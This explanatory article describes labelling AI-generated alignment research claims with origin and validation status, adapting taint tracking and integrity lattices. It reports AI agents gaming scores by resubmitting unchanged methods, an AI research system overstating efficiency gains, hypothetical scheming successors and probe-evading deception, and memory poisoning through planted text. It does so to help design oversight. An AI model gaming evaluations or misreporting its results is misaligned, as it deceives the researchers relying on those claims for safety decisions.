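# Tracking the origin and validation status of AI-generated research claims

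## What is tracked, and the idea taken from computer security

Tracking the origin and validation status of research claims means recording who or what produced each claim and which checks it has passed, and carrying that record into any later work that builds on the claim. This is needed because AI systems produce research faster than people can check it. The central technique comes from computer security, where engineers have tracked untrusted data through programs for decades. Mistakes could be unusually harmful in alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, because its results inform decisions about whether a powerful model is safe to release.

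A claim here is a single statement that is either true or false and can be checked separately from the paper it appears in. One example is "this method cuts sycophancy by a fifth on this benchmark", where sycophancy is a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. Another is "this benchmark measures sycophancy". A paper contains many claims, and some can be true while others are false. For example, a rerun may reproduce the one-fifth reduction exactly even though the benchmark actually measures politeness.

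Each claim gets a label, a machine-readable record of its origin and validation status. The origin is who or what produced the claim: a person, a named model version, an executed experiment, or a mixture. The validation status lists which checks the claim has passed, failed or not undergone, who ran them, and on which version. Neither establishes whether the claim is true. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026), a proposal for logging the work of AI scientists, treats every claim as an object with its own evidence and verification result. It describes that object as "a stable handle for review", not a guarantee that the claim is right.

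### How an unchecked claim reaches a deployment decision

AI agents already produce more research claims than people can check by rerunning the experiments. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour and submitted the result for scoring. The agents wrote up 1,601 methods. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour the study paid its human researchers.

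AI-generated research will increase because the AI laboratories want it. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that an automated AI researcher can also be an alignment researcher. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) calls using AI to speed up safety research the labs' main alignment strategy.

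In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) imagine a series of AI agents, each more capable than the last. Copies of the current agent work with human researchers to study how to align its successor. Their work ends in an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that the successor is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys the successor, which then helps assess the next agent.

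Nobody can measure alignment directly, since that would mean putting a model where it could do serious harm and watching what it does. Researchers measure proxies, such as honesty tests or signals read from inside the network, and then judge what the results imply about alignment. A mistake about a proxy therefore carries over into the work that relies on it. Bowkis and colleagues observe that if an agent invents a flawed metric, the flaw spreads to all later research that optimises against it.

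In most fields, somebody eventually finds and corrects such a mistake. Carlsmith's April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* contrasts a failed training run in ordinary AI development with a critical flaw in the safety case for a dangerous model. After the failed run, the team can try again. After the safety failure, there may be no second try, or only one that comes after serious harm.

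An invented chain of six claims illustrates the path. The claims involve two models, M1 and the larger M2, and a probe. The probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs) and outputs a score for some property, in this case deception.

| Claim | Statement | Rests on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C1 | The probe detects deception in M1 | An experiment on M1 |
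| C2 | The probe still works on M2 | C1 |
| C3 | A training method reduces deception, as measured by the probe | C1 |
| C4 | M2, trained this way, rarely deceives | C2 and C3 |
| C5 | A line in M2's safety assessment: the risk from deception is low | C4, or C6 |
| C6 | A separate audit finds little deception in M2 | The auditors' own tests |

Suppose an AI agent produced C1 using data in which the deceptive answers were all longer than the honest ones, so the probe learned to detect length. Nobody reran the experiment with better data. A second team then tests the probe on M2 with the same data, and it does well, so C2 looks confirmed. A third team finds a training method that lowers the probe's score by making answers shorter. C4 combines the two results. Whoever signs C5 reads C4 and finds it well argued, but has probably never looked at the experiment behind C1.

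In the table, C4 depends on C2 "and" C3, so it fails if either one fails. C5 depends on C4 "or" C6, so it has two support sets (groups of claims that suffice for a conclusion), one containing only C4 and the other only C6. If C1 fails, the audit may still support C5.

### Taint tracking

Security engineers met a similar problem in ordinary software. Here is a short program that looks up a visitor in a database:

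```
name  = read_web_form()                      # source
greet = "Hello, " + name                     # propagation
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"   # propagation
limit = 10
run_on_database(query)                       # sink
```

Most visitors type their names, but a malicious one can type a fragment of database code, and the last line will run it. The programmer can't know in advance which visitors are malicious, so taint tracking puts a mark, the taint, on everything that comes in through the web form, which is the *source*. Any value the program computes from a marked one gets the mark too. This is *propagation*, and it marks both `greet` and `query` but leaves `limit` clean. The database call is the *sink*, the place where bad data would do damage. Before the call runs, the system checks for the mark and refuses to run it if the mark is there.

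The greeting keeps its mark permanently, but this doesn't matter because the greeting never reaches the database. A mark means only that a value depends on something nobody has vouched for, not that the value is harmful. A programmer can remove the mark from the name by passing the name through a function that neutralises database code, and the program's safety then depends on that function.

In research, the source is the point where an AI system's output, such as C1, enters the literature or a laboratory's internal records. Propagation is citation or reuse, including reuse of code, data and measuring instruments. For example, C3 depends on C1 because a falling probe score indicates less deception only if the probe detects deception. The sink is the safety decision that C5 supports. The neutralising function corresponds to endorsement, an authorised act that raises a claim's status after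 a check.

There is a harder case, and it has a counterpart in research too. Consider this fragment:

```
if name == "admin":
    discount = 50
else:
    discount = 0
```

The value of `name` determines `discount` even though none of its characters are copied there. Someone who sees the discount therefore learns something about the name, and can control the discount by controlling the name. Security researchers call this an implicit flow, and a tracker that follows only copying and arithmetic misses it. The same thing happens in research when a team drops a line of work, or decides which layer of a network to study, because it believes C1. The team's paper may never cite C1, in which case a tracker built on citations would miss the influence.

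### Denning's lattice and Biba's rule

One mark, present or absent, is often too coarse. A claim whose code nobody has reviewed and a claim that nobody has replicated are both unfinished, but in different ways. The theory for handling many labels at once is older than most of the tools. In 1976 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published a model of information flow with five parts: the objects that hold information, the processes that move it, a set of security classes, an operator ⊕ that gives the class of a combination, and a relation → that fixes from which class to which other class information may flow. Write [x] for the class of x. If a program computes z from x and y, the model permits the step only when

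[x] ⊕ [y] → [z].

For research claims, a class can be a set of outstanding doubts. The operator ⊕ is then set union, so if C2 carries {not replicated} and C3 carries {code not reviewed}, C4 starts with both doubts. The relation → is the subset relation, so a claim may flow to any place that allows all the doubts it carries. An internal discussion forum might allow both. A safety assessment that allows none has the empty set as its class, so C4 can't flow there.

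Two possible doubts give four classes. The empty set is at the bottom, the set of both doubts is at the top, and the two single doubts are in between, with neither ranked above the other. This structure is called a lattice because any two classes have a least class above them both and a greatest class below them both. The practical benefit is that if each step in a chain obeys the rule, the whole chain does, so the person signing C5 can rely on the label of C4 without reading back to C1. This holds only if the record includes every step and the starting labels are right.

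Much early work of this kind aimed to keep classified data from leaking into unclassified files. Research claims need the opposite protection, which keeps bad data from contaminating good data. Kenneth Biba, at the MITRE Corporation, worked out rules for this in the 1970s. Every person, program and file gets an integrity level. Under Biba's *strict* rule, a program may read only from its own level or higher and write only to its own level or lower, so doubtful data cannot move up. Ray (2018) notes that information flows from top to bottom in Biba's model and from bottom to top in the classic secrecy model, and that the two are fundamentally equivalent because top and bottom are relative terms. In the example above, listing the checks that C2 and C3 have passed instead of their doubts, and giving C4 only the checks they share, would produce the same lattice upside down.

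Biba also described two looser policies, which fit research at least as well as the strict one. Under the *low-water mark* policy, a program may read anything, but its own level drops to the lowest level it has read, and it can then write only at or below that level. Under the *ring* policy, a program may read anything and keep its level, and only its writing is restricted. Ordinary scientific citation resembles the ring policy, because a respected laboratory can build on an unchecked preprint without its own paper losing standing.

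A workable arrangement for research would probably use the low-water mark for work in progress, so that people and agents can explore shaky results, and apply the strict rule just before a safety decision. The low-water mark has a known weakness, though. When an agent reads one doubtful claim, its trust level drops to that of the claim, and so does the level of everything it writes afterwards, even on unrelated topics. After a few weeks of normal reading, everything may be at the lowest level. This is called over-tainting, which means that so much is marked as untrusted that the mark no longer distinguishes anything.

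Taint tracking follows what influenced a claim, but a reader of research mostly wants to know what supports it. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of record-keeping in AI agents, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate the two. A tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. They also note that the same retrieved passage is "evidence" to people who study citation and a "taint source" to people who study security. Both relations are worth recording for a claim like C4, because a reviewer can use the record of support to see what to check, and the record of influence matters when somebody may have tampered with the inputs.

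Plain taint tracking also cannot represent the "or" in C5. A program that joins two strings needs both of them, and a mark on either one spreads to the result. The unchanged rule would mark C5 as doubtful because of C1, even if the audit in C6 were flawless. Tracking research claims therefore needs an extra rule for alternative support.

The mapping has one more gap, at the last inference in the chain. C4 can be false even if C1, C2 and C3 are all true and thoroughly checked. If the training method optimised directly against the probe, M2 may have learned to deceive in a way the probe no longer detects. C2 would still be true, because it describes M2 before that training. Propagation carries forward doubts about the premises but doesn't test whether the conclusion follows from them, so C4 needs its own check.

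### Why the author belongs in the label

A claim's label has to depend partly on the agent that wrote it, and not only on the agent's inputs, because an agent that reads nothing but replicated work can still invent a number. *Integrity*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides on Biba's model, explains that integrity differs from secrecy in this way, since people can introduce bad information without having read any but can't leak a secret they haven't read.

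Carlsmith's essay explains more fully what knowing the author adds. It distinguishes *output-focused* evaluation, which examines the thing produced, from *process-focused* evaluation, which examines whatever produced it. One can judge a string theory textbook by trying to follow the physics, or by looking at the professors' reputations and the peer review. Most real judgements mix the two, often without anyone noticing. In Carlsmith's example, a detective hears a detailed, consistent alibi from a suspect, Bob, and believes it partly because of the detail and partly because Bob doesn't seem able to make up a story that good. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence.

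Code review works the same way. A review may catch innocent bugs and still miss those that an employee hides on purpose, so its value depends on what the reviewer knows about the employee. Reviewers often have good evidence that their human colleagues are mostly trying to do honest work. Carlsmith thinks such evidence may be harder to get for AI systems, and that process-focused evaluation matters more as evaluators become less able to judge the output.

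In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a monitor that read the agents' full work logs after each run flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of those cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that random variation in scoring would produce a higher score. A lucky score looks the same as an earned one on a leaderboard, so the two can be told apart only by reading the log of what the agent did.

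A label that records only "AI" as the origin is too vague to be much use. It should name the model version and point to the log, so that if a version later turns out to game its scores, people can find the claims it made. But origin alone shouldn't determine whether a claim is accepted. In the same experiment, the best AI methods beat the best human ideas on all seven problems for which humans had proposed any. The comparison favors the AI agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas and each AI figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Even so, a rule that treated "made by AI" as "probably wrong" would have rejected good methods.

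### What people have proposed and built

The most complete sketch of the general idea is "provenance tracing", one of five technologies in *Design Sketches* (2025) from the research organisation Forethought. It would let readers call up the chain of citations, data and assumptions behind any claim in a paper, news story or chatbot's answer. The system would break documents into atomic claims and tag each by context, originality and objectivity. It would build a tree from explicit citations, infer missing links probabilistically, and compute a reliability score from the quality of the sources at each level, checking for circular citations and conflicts of interest. A public repository would hold the assessments and let people endorse or object to individual links.

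In this design, if the system can't trace an AI's answer back to sources, it can treat the answer as a weak source and give it little trust, which would also give developers a reason to build models whose answers people can audit. This is close to marking data at the source and letting the mark spread, except that the design uses numerical scores. Under Denning's rule, one unreviewed premise marks every conclusion that depends on it, however many good premises also support that conclusion. A numerical score might let good premises offset the unreviewed one, depending on the formula, which Forethought leaves open.

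Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle, but it names some practical ones. Language models make mistakes, and these would accumulate as the system repeatedly applied the models to claims and then to the sources of those claims. Full coverage would be expensive. If the system is useful only at scale, its builders would get little early feedback on their design choices. The proposal is still a sketch and isn't specific to alignment.

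People have built or specified several of the parts for AI-assisted research in general. *ResearchLoop* (2026) lets a paper assert a claim only once its evidence, provenance, scope and audit status fit the type of claim; until then the claim stays a hypothesis or a plan. *ScientistOne* (2026) requires a recorded chain from every claim to a grounding source. The part most like taint tracking comes from a project on AI tutoring, *Geist in the Machine* (2026), which keeps a ledger of its own claims and evaluates them in order of dependence. If the claim about the size of its dataset failed, the ledger would automatically block the main statistical result, and then the five claims that depend on it.

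As of December 2026, no laboratory or research group appears to have published a working system that labels claims in alignment research and passes their status on to later claims, though one may exist inside a company. The paper by Bowkis and colleagues, which describes the danger in the most detail, ends with a research agenda that covers better measurement of agents, generalisation and oversight, but not labelling claims.

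The closest working system is the one Chen and colleagues built for their agents. Before training anything, an agent has to write a short paper on its method, without results. The system then freezes the text so that the agent can't rewrite its rationale after the method is scored. One monitor checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as the use of benchmark data. Another compares the code with the paper and rejects the method if they differ in any way that matters. Approval applies only to that exact code, so any edit requires a new approval. In terms of labels, the system records an origin, ties a check to a version and prevents the evaluator from scoring a method without approval.

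Chen and colleagues' system does not track propagation, although results plainly spread between its agents. The agents post each result, with a snapshot of the code, to a shared forum, where others can read and extend it. Sharing seems to help them. In a test on sycophancy, the agents closed about 23% of the gap to a perfect score with the forum and 17% without it, though each condition was run only once. The monitor for cheating works only after a run has ended, by which time other agents may have built on a method it later flags. Chen and colleagues exclude the flagged methods, and no cheating attempt became a method they report, but their main text describes no step for finding and rechecking methods derived from a flagged one.

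## Writing the label: the claim, its origin and its checks

Before labeling the claims in a paper, someone has to decide where one claim ends and the next begins. A label applies to everything in the claim, so if a single claim includes both a sound result and a doubtful inference from it, a check on the result will seem to cover the inference too.

In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the ordinary paper with an Agent-Native Research Artifact (ARA), a folder of linked files that AI agents can search and run. They keep their own project in this format, with 16 labelled claims. One, headed "Negative knowledge is the highest-value signal", has the status *supported*. Negative knowledge here means the record of failed attempts. The main evidence is a test with 35 questions about failed approaches. AI agents that read the ARA version scored 81.4%,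 and agents that read an ordinary write-up with its code scored 15.7%. That result is sound but unsurprising, since the ordinary write-up left the failures out. It doesn't establish that failure records are the most valuable thing to keep, although the status *supported* covers that claim too. The label also cites an experiment in which agents tried to improve on existing solutions to five problems, and the agents with the failure records ended up behind on two.

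C1 in the running example, "the probe detects deception in M1", has the same flaw. It combines a measurement, C1a (the probe gives higher scores to the deceptive answers in a certain data set), with an inference (the probe is responding to deception). Rerunning the experiment would confirm C1a exactly, but C1 would still be false because the probe responds to length. If C1a has its own label, a successful rerun no longer counts as a check on C1.

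A reasonable rule is to split a claim wherever a check could pass one part and fail the other. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) applies this rule to ambiguous wording in its framework for checking AI-produced results. If a sentence has two readings, and one could be true while the other is false, the software checks each as a separate claim. For example, "every natural number has a positive square" is false if 0 counts as a natural number and true if it doesn't. In the paper's own trial, one ambiguous claim became two, and the software refuted one and proved the other. The framework also freezes the list of claims before checking starts, so that nobody can replace a hard claim with an easier one unnoticed.

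Units can also be too small. PaperBench, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can reproduce machine-learning papers, breaks 23 papers into 8,921 requirements, or nearly 400 per paper. Liu and colleagues report that one paper has about 1,273, because its checklist covers every combination of four equations, four network widths, five learning rates and three optimisers. At ten minutes per requirement, a person would need more than 200 hours to check that paper.

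Very small claims also mean little on their own. Another PaperBench checklist requires a particular optimiser with a learning rate of 5e-6. The code either meets that requirement or doesn't, but no later researcher will build on that fact alone. They will build on the comparison that all these runs support, and the learning rate can be listed among that larger claim's conditions. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* leaves each field to decide how large a claim should be. For alignment research, a good default is probably the smallest statement that somebody else would cite or reuse, split further only if its parts need different checks.

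### The fields of a label

The claim record in an ARA is a useful starting point because it is short and readable by people. It contains a statement, a status (*hypothesis*, *testing* or *supported*), an origin tag, falsification criteria, a pointer to the proof, a list of the claims it depends on, and keywords. "Proof" here means an experiment and its raw output. The output is in a separate folder, so an agent can rerun the experiment without access to the reported numbers, which prevents it from copying them.

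The falsification criteria need the most care. Liu and colleagues also claim that their AI tool converts PDF papers into the new format "without information loss". They would count this as disproved if accuracy fell by more than 5% when agents answered questions from the converted version. A conversion that lowered accuracy by four points would pass this test despite having lost information. Writing the claim and the test side by side makes the mismatch visible, and the author can then weaken the claim or tighten the test.

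A label for alignment research needs some fields that the ARA claim record lacks. A claim's conditions should have their own field, since results about one model often don't hold for the next. Each check also needs a date, alongside its checker and version. Liu and colleagues put some of these details in a separate certificate, the ARA Seal, which has a timestamp and a result for each tested claim.

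The version matters because people keep editing after a check. *AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026), which presents a workbench for AI-assisted research, describes a test session with an incorrect first result, a reviewed correction, a later unreviewed revision and a planned step that was never carried out. After the session was exported and imported into another project, each review was still attached to the version the reviewer had seen, so the correction's approval did not carry over to the later revision. The planned step was still recorded as a plan. An ordinary project log could easily lose both distinctions, especially if an AI agent summarized it.

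### Four origin tags

Every event recorded in an ARA gets one of four origin tags: *user* for something the researcher stated; *ai-suggested* for an idea the AI proposed; *ai-executed* for something the AI did, such as running an experiment; and *user-revised* for an AI suggestion that the researcher changed.

The coding agent fills in the labels at the end of each working session, following a set of instructions to review the conversation, files and outputs. It picks out the decisions, experiments, dead ends and claims, and tags each one. An *ai-suggested* entry keeps its tag until the researcher explicitly confirms it. This takes the researcher almost no effort, whereas earlier schemes for documenting the research process mostly failed because nobody wanted to do the extra work.

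The tags are too coarse, however. They don't identify the model or its version. Each claim gets only one tag, although several people and systems may have contributed to it in different ways. Both claims described above carry *ai-executed*, so a reader learns that an AI ran something but not who thought of the claim. There is also no counterpart to *user-revised* for a person's claim that an AI revises. If a researcher writes "the probe may detect deception" and an AI editor changes "may detect" to "detects", none of the four tags fits.

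Another problem is that a suggestion can become a claim without the researcher's explicit approval. The agent first stores loose observations in a holding area, then moves one into the formal record when it infers from the conversation that the researcher considers it settled. It accepts an explicit "yes", but it also accepts silence if the researcher has changed the subject, hasn't returned to the observation within five turns and has left no question open. An AI's suggestion could therefore enter the list of claims because the researcher got busy with something else. It would still carry the tag *ai-suggested*, which correctly records its origin, but this would help only readers who look at the tag.

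### Why the status should not be one score

If the label gave C1 a single score of 0.6, a reader couldn't tell whether someone had rerun the code, repeated the experiment from scratch or only read the write-up. These checks are for different questions, and a combined score doesn't show which questions remain open.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What remains open for C1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
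| Rerun of the same code on the same data | The reported score follows from that code and data | Whether the data separates deception from length |
| Independent replication with new code and data | The effect doesn't depend on the first team's materials | Whether both teams made the same mistake |
| Human reading | A named person found no flaw in what they read | Everything they skipped or misjudged |
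| Formal proof | A precisely stated theorem follows from the axioms | Everything, since C1 is an empirical claim |

Even the strongest check applies only to what the checker received. Eigner and colleagues separate the claim in the paper, the *artefact* that the software checks (a formal theorem, say, or a statistics script) and the verdict. Good software gives reliable verdicts on the artefact, but it can't check whether the artefact matches the claim, and the two can differ when an AI system has translated one into the other. In one published formalisation of a proof, an estimate had m+5 derivatives where the author's text had m+4. In another example, the proof checker still accepted the formal statement after "odd" was replaced with "prime". Both proofs are correct, but they prove something other than what the author wrote.

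For this reason, Eigner and colleagues give each claim one of five verdicts on how well the check matched the claim:

- *faithful*: the auditor found no difference;
- *proof-changed*: the claim holds, but by a different argument from the author's;
- *statement-changed*: the software checked something else;
- *undecided*: nobody can tell whether the two match;
- *not proven*: a faithful attempt failed.

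If several apply, *statement-changed* takes priority because a reader would otherwise mistake the result for an answer to the author's question. The framework allows the word "proved" only for a general proof or an exact certificate, and uses "checked on examples" for a test on a few cases.

This precision matters even for simple checks, such as looking for an AI-written paper's numbers in the experiment's output. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of misattributed numbers in papers by AI research agents, found that this check accepted 87% of the claims whose number had the wrong source or none, and 95% in an earlier sample. Experiments produce so many numbers that some value nearly always matches. A stricter version also scored whether the number came from the right source. About 95% of the claims it accepted were properly traceable, but it accepted only 34% of the traceable claims. A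 label that says "numbers checked" could refer to either method, even though passing the first is almost no evidence that a number is traceable and failing the second is only weak evidence that anything is wrong.

A single score also tends to merge "not checked" with "failed", since both may end up as zero. The systems described here keep them separate. The automated review that Liu and colleagues propose marks a claim *unverified* if the computing budget runs out before the claim is checked. The workbench in *AIPOCH Open-Science* marks a review *stale* if the reviewed content has since changed, and *verification unavailable* if the software can't determine whether it has. The distinction matters because if nobody has tested C1 on better data, somebody should run that experiment, whereas if the probe has already failed the test, the laboratory should stop relying on C1 and look at C2 and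 C3.

### Ladders and separate dimensions

A common compromise is a ladder of named states. F(AI)²R, a project at the German Aerospace Center in Augsburg, uses one to track the claims in its own paper about AI-assisted research. F(AI)²R's *Methodology* lists five states:

- *unverified*: nobody has attached evidence;
- *needs-research*: the authors know evidence is missing and plan to look for it;
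- *ai-confirmed*: an AI agent has checked the claim against a source;
- *human-confirmed*: a human author has checked both the source and the inference;
- *source-vendored*: the project's repository contains a copy of the source.

F(AI)²R's *Provenance verification* (2026) adds *lit-retrieved* for sources that someone has found and *lit-read* for sources that a human has read. According to *Human–AI collaboration process*, another project page, the human author decides when a claim moves from *ai-confirmed* to *human-confirmed*, so an AI agent can't mark its own work *human-confirmed*.

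Named states are easier to interpret than a number, but this ladder still puts answers to different questions on a single scale. *Human-confirmed* concerns the reasoning, while *source-vendored* concerns whether a copy of the source is on file. The project considers a section finished when every claim in it has reached either state. As written, this rule would accept a claim whose source is on file even if no human has checked the claim against it.

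In May 2026, the project counted 51 entries at *ai-confirmed*, 21 at *human-confirmed*, 10 at *source-vendored* and 5 at lower states. (The total is 87, but the record held only 37 claims, so the count seems to include sources.) More than half of the entries had an AI's confirmation and nothing higher. The project says that its records certify the form of the documentation, not the truth of the claims, and that they don't show whether the person who signed off had only skimmed the abstract. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) similarly says that its "proof ladder" rates how well scientists monitored the AI's role, not whether the result is accurate.

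The alternative is to give each question its own field. He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, do this for AI agents with long-term memory. Their worry is an agent that reads a planted sentence in some document, stores it as a fact about its user, and months later tells the user "You asked me to share this information publicly." They deal with statements about the agent and its user, but most of their distinctions carry over to research:

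- *Storage*: is the claim in the official record?
- *Authorship*: did the named source really write it?
- *Support*: does the recorded evidence satisfy the stated policy?
- *Stance*: is it an observation, a report of what someone else said, or a hypothesis?

None of these settles whether the claim is true. He and Yu add that a lack of support doesn't make a claim false, so their system may answer *unknown* when it finds no support, but may never deny the claim for that reason. Their rules also stop a model's guess from becoming an observation, however often agents store and summarise it. An agent that finds "the probe detects deception" in another agent's notes could record at most that the other agent reported it.

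He and Yu tested their rules on 24 cases they wrote by hand. The full set of rules blocked all 19 unsupported statements and let through all five legitimate ones. A simpler rule that relied on source tags let through 18 of the 19 unsupported statements, which illustrates why an origin tag can't replace the other fields. The cases test the coded rules, not a language model in use, and He and Yu chose them to exercise these distinctions, so the results don't indicate how often such errors occur in practice.

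GRADE, an older scheme that many medical guideline panels use, rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts low. Raters then lower the rating for problems such as bias, imprecision or inconsistent results, or raise it for reasons such as a very large effect, and they record their reasons for each change. Each outcome gets a single rating, so a panel can be confident that a drug prevents strokes but unsure whether it causes bleeding.

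The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gives computer science papers separate badges. Some cover whether the code and data are available and usable. *Results Reproduced* means that another team obtained the main results partly with the authors' materials, and *Results Replicated* means that it did so without them. Separate badges are the right structure for a label, but each badge covers a whole paper, and a missing badge might mean that the check failed or that nobody tried it. The paper behind C1 could earn *Results Reproduced* despite its flawed data, because the same data would yield the same score again.

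A label for research claims can record reasons, as GRADE does, and keep different checks separate, as ACM does. It could also record how thorough each evaluation was, which *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) proposes so that many quick endorsements can't outweigh one detailed audit.

### A label for C1

Here is what a full label for C1 might look like, with invented details:

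```
id:             C1, version 2
statement:      Probe P1 detects deception in model M1.
conditions:     M1 as of 3 March; short factual questions in English;
                lies that the prompt instructed M1 to tell
disproved if:   given one deceptive and one honest answer of equal
                length, P1 scores the deceptive one higher in fewer
                than 70% of pairs
origin:
  proposed by:  agent A (model version 4.1)
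  run by:       agent A, run 0417
  written by:   agent A; R. Osei changed "may detect" to "detects"
  known from:   session log (agent A); own statement (R. Osei)
rests on:       C1a (P1 scores deceptive answers higher in data set D1)
checks:
  reading of the write-up:     passed; R. Osei; version 2; 14 March
  inspection of data set D1:   not attempted
  test with equal lengths:     not attempted
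  replication with new data:   not completed, out of computing time;
                               agent B; version 1; 10 March
  formal proof:                not applicable
```

The rerun of the code belongs in the label of C1a, perhaps as "passed; agent B; code version 9f2c; 9 March". Anyone deciding whether to rely on C1 can now see that nobody has run the test that could disprove it, and that its single pass is not an independent check because the only person who read the write-up was the one who strengthened its wording.

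The label is useful only if its "disproved if" line sets a good test. That line mentions equal lengths because its writer had considered length as an alternative explanation. Agent A, which built a data set with this flaw, might have written "P1 scores below 70% on new questions from D1", a test the probe would pass easily. It therefore seems wise to have someone other than the claim's producer write this line, or at least review it before anyone runs a check.

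### Can the origin field be truthful?

The origin field depends on somebody knowing who did what and saying so, and published papers give little reason to expect this. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) found that about 70% of 5,114 leading journals had policies on AI use, nearly all of which required disclosure. Yet a search of the methods and acknowledgements of 75,172 papers published since 2023 found only 76, or about 0.1%, that disclosed AI help with the writing. The rate was rising but was still only 0.43% in early 2025. The study estimates that about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it.

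Disclosure is much more common where the venue asks for it directly. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026), which covers 1.8 million articles, found statements of AI use in 1.1% of engineering articles from 2024 and 3.7% of those from 2025. These statements were concentrated at one publisher, Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate declaration. In computer science, *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found disclosures in 40% of papers accepted at the EMNLP 2025 conference and 64% of submissions to ICLR 2026. The studies count different things, and AI use was growing, but the differences are large enough that how each venue asks probably explains much of them. A paper without a disclosure may still contain AI-generated claims, so the default value for origin should be "unknown", not "human".

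When authors do disclose AI use, they often say little about its role in their claims. Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed 109 computer scientists, who thought disclosure mattered most when AI had helped with research design or when humans had been little involved. Authors mostly disclosed that AI had polished their text or edited their code. Respondents also expected authors to accept responsibility for AI-assisted work, yet authors didn't do so in 98% of the EMNLP statements and 77% of the ICLR ones. These gaps may exist partly because none of the four major computing societies' policies specifies what details a disclosure should contain.

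Software that detects AI-written text can't establish where a research claim came from. The method He and Bu used estimates the share of AI-written text across a large group of papers, but it can't judge a single manuscript or distinguish text a model lightly polished from text it wrote entirely. Even a perfect detector would identify only whether a person or a model chose the words, and a model may have polished a sentence about an experiment that a human designed and ran.

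When people and models edit each other's text, asking what share of a claim is AI-made is unlikely to produce a useful answer. It is easier to establish who performed a particular act. *ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines for AI-assisted literature reviews, takes this approach to data extracted from studies, recording which fields an AI filled in beforehand, which a human entered, and which someone confirmed against the source. The label for C1 likewise records separately who proposed the claim, who ran the experiment and who wrote the sentence.

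Logs made during the work are better evidence of these acts than a statement written months later, but they have gaps. ARA's automatic tagging works only if the coding agent is present throughout the project, so it would miss an idea that a researcher got from a chatbot in another window. The instructions for converting PDF-only papers into ARAs don't list origin among a claim's required fields. In May 2026, none of the 26 activities in F(AI)²R's record had a link to a session transcript, so readers had to take its attributions on trust. Eigner and colleagues also point out that AI agents make many small decisions as they work, such as weakening a test or adding an assumption, and that most people never open the reasoning in which those decisions appear.

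For these reasons, the label for C1 includes a "known from" line, which separates what a log recorded from what somebody stated. A claim of unknown origin can still pass a rerun or a replication, since those checks don't depend on who wrote it. But if the model that produced the claim later proves unreliable, nobody can trace the claim back to it.

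## Recording what each claim rests on

The "rests on" line in the label for C1 names one other claim, C1a. Filling in that line for every claim produces the dependency graph, the record of which claims rest on which other claims, data and code. AI agents already log nearly everything they do, but software mostly can't build this graph from the logs because they leave out which evidence supports which claim.

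### Why a log is not enough

The standard vocabulary for such logs is PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) set out in *PROV-DM* (2013). PROV describes how something was produced in terms of *entities* (files, datasets, documents), *activities* that use entities and generate new ones, and *agents* (the people, organisations or software responsible). W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives the example of a blogger, Betty, who suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. She learns from the record that Derek, who works for Chart Generators Inc., combined a government dataset with a list of regions and drew the chart from the result, so she knows which dataset to open and whom to ask.

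For the team behind C3, the claim that a training method reduces deception, part of such a log might look like this:

```
used(evaluation_13, trained_model)
used(evaluation_13, probe_P1)
wasGeneratedBy(scores_13, evaluation_13)
used(writing, scores_13)
used(writing, paper_with_C1)
used(writing, survey_of_probes)
wasGeneratedBy(paper_with_C3, writing)
```

The writer relied on the paper with C1 and only glanced at the survey, but the log records both the same way. It would also record a paper that contradicted C3 that way.

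PROV also has a stronger relation, *derivation*, for cases where one entity exists or has its content at least partly because of another. Under W3C's formal rules, if a record states that one entity derives from another through a named activity, software may infer that the activity used the older entity and generated the newer one. The rules don't include the reverse inference, from use to derivation. They also don't chain derivations together, so if C4's paper derives from C3's and C3's from C1's, software can't conclude that C4's derives from C1's. Derivation doesn't imply support either, since a paper that refutes C1 also derives partly from C1.

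PROV's rules allow software to infer influence from use, so such a log is a good record of what influenced C3, but not of what supports it.

Run trackers such as MLflow and DVC, which machine-learning teams use to record the code and data behind each experiment, have the same limit. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which The AI Scientist, an automated research system from Sakana AI, was asked to make neural network training more efficient while keeping accuracy. The method it tried raised accuracy but needed 23% more computation and 18% more time, yet the resulting paper claimed improved training efficiency. The logs showed what had run but not that the efficiency claim rested on the accuracy figures, and independent evaluators spent hours going through the code and logs to work out what had happened. Rerunning the agent wouldn't have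 answered the question, since a model may make different choices the second time.

A record of support for C3 would contain something like this instead:

```
C3 rests on, together:
  scores_13, lines 40-52   the probe's score fell from 0.62 to 0.31
  C1, version 2            the probe's score measures deception
```

Somebody has to write these lines, and the easiest time is while writing the claim itself.

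### ScientistOne's evidence tags

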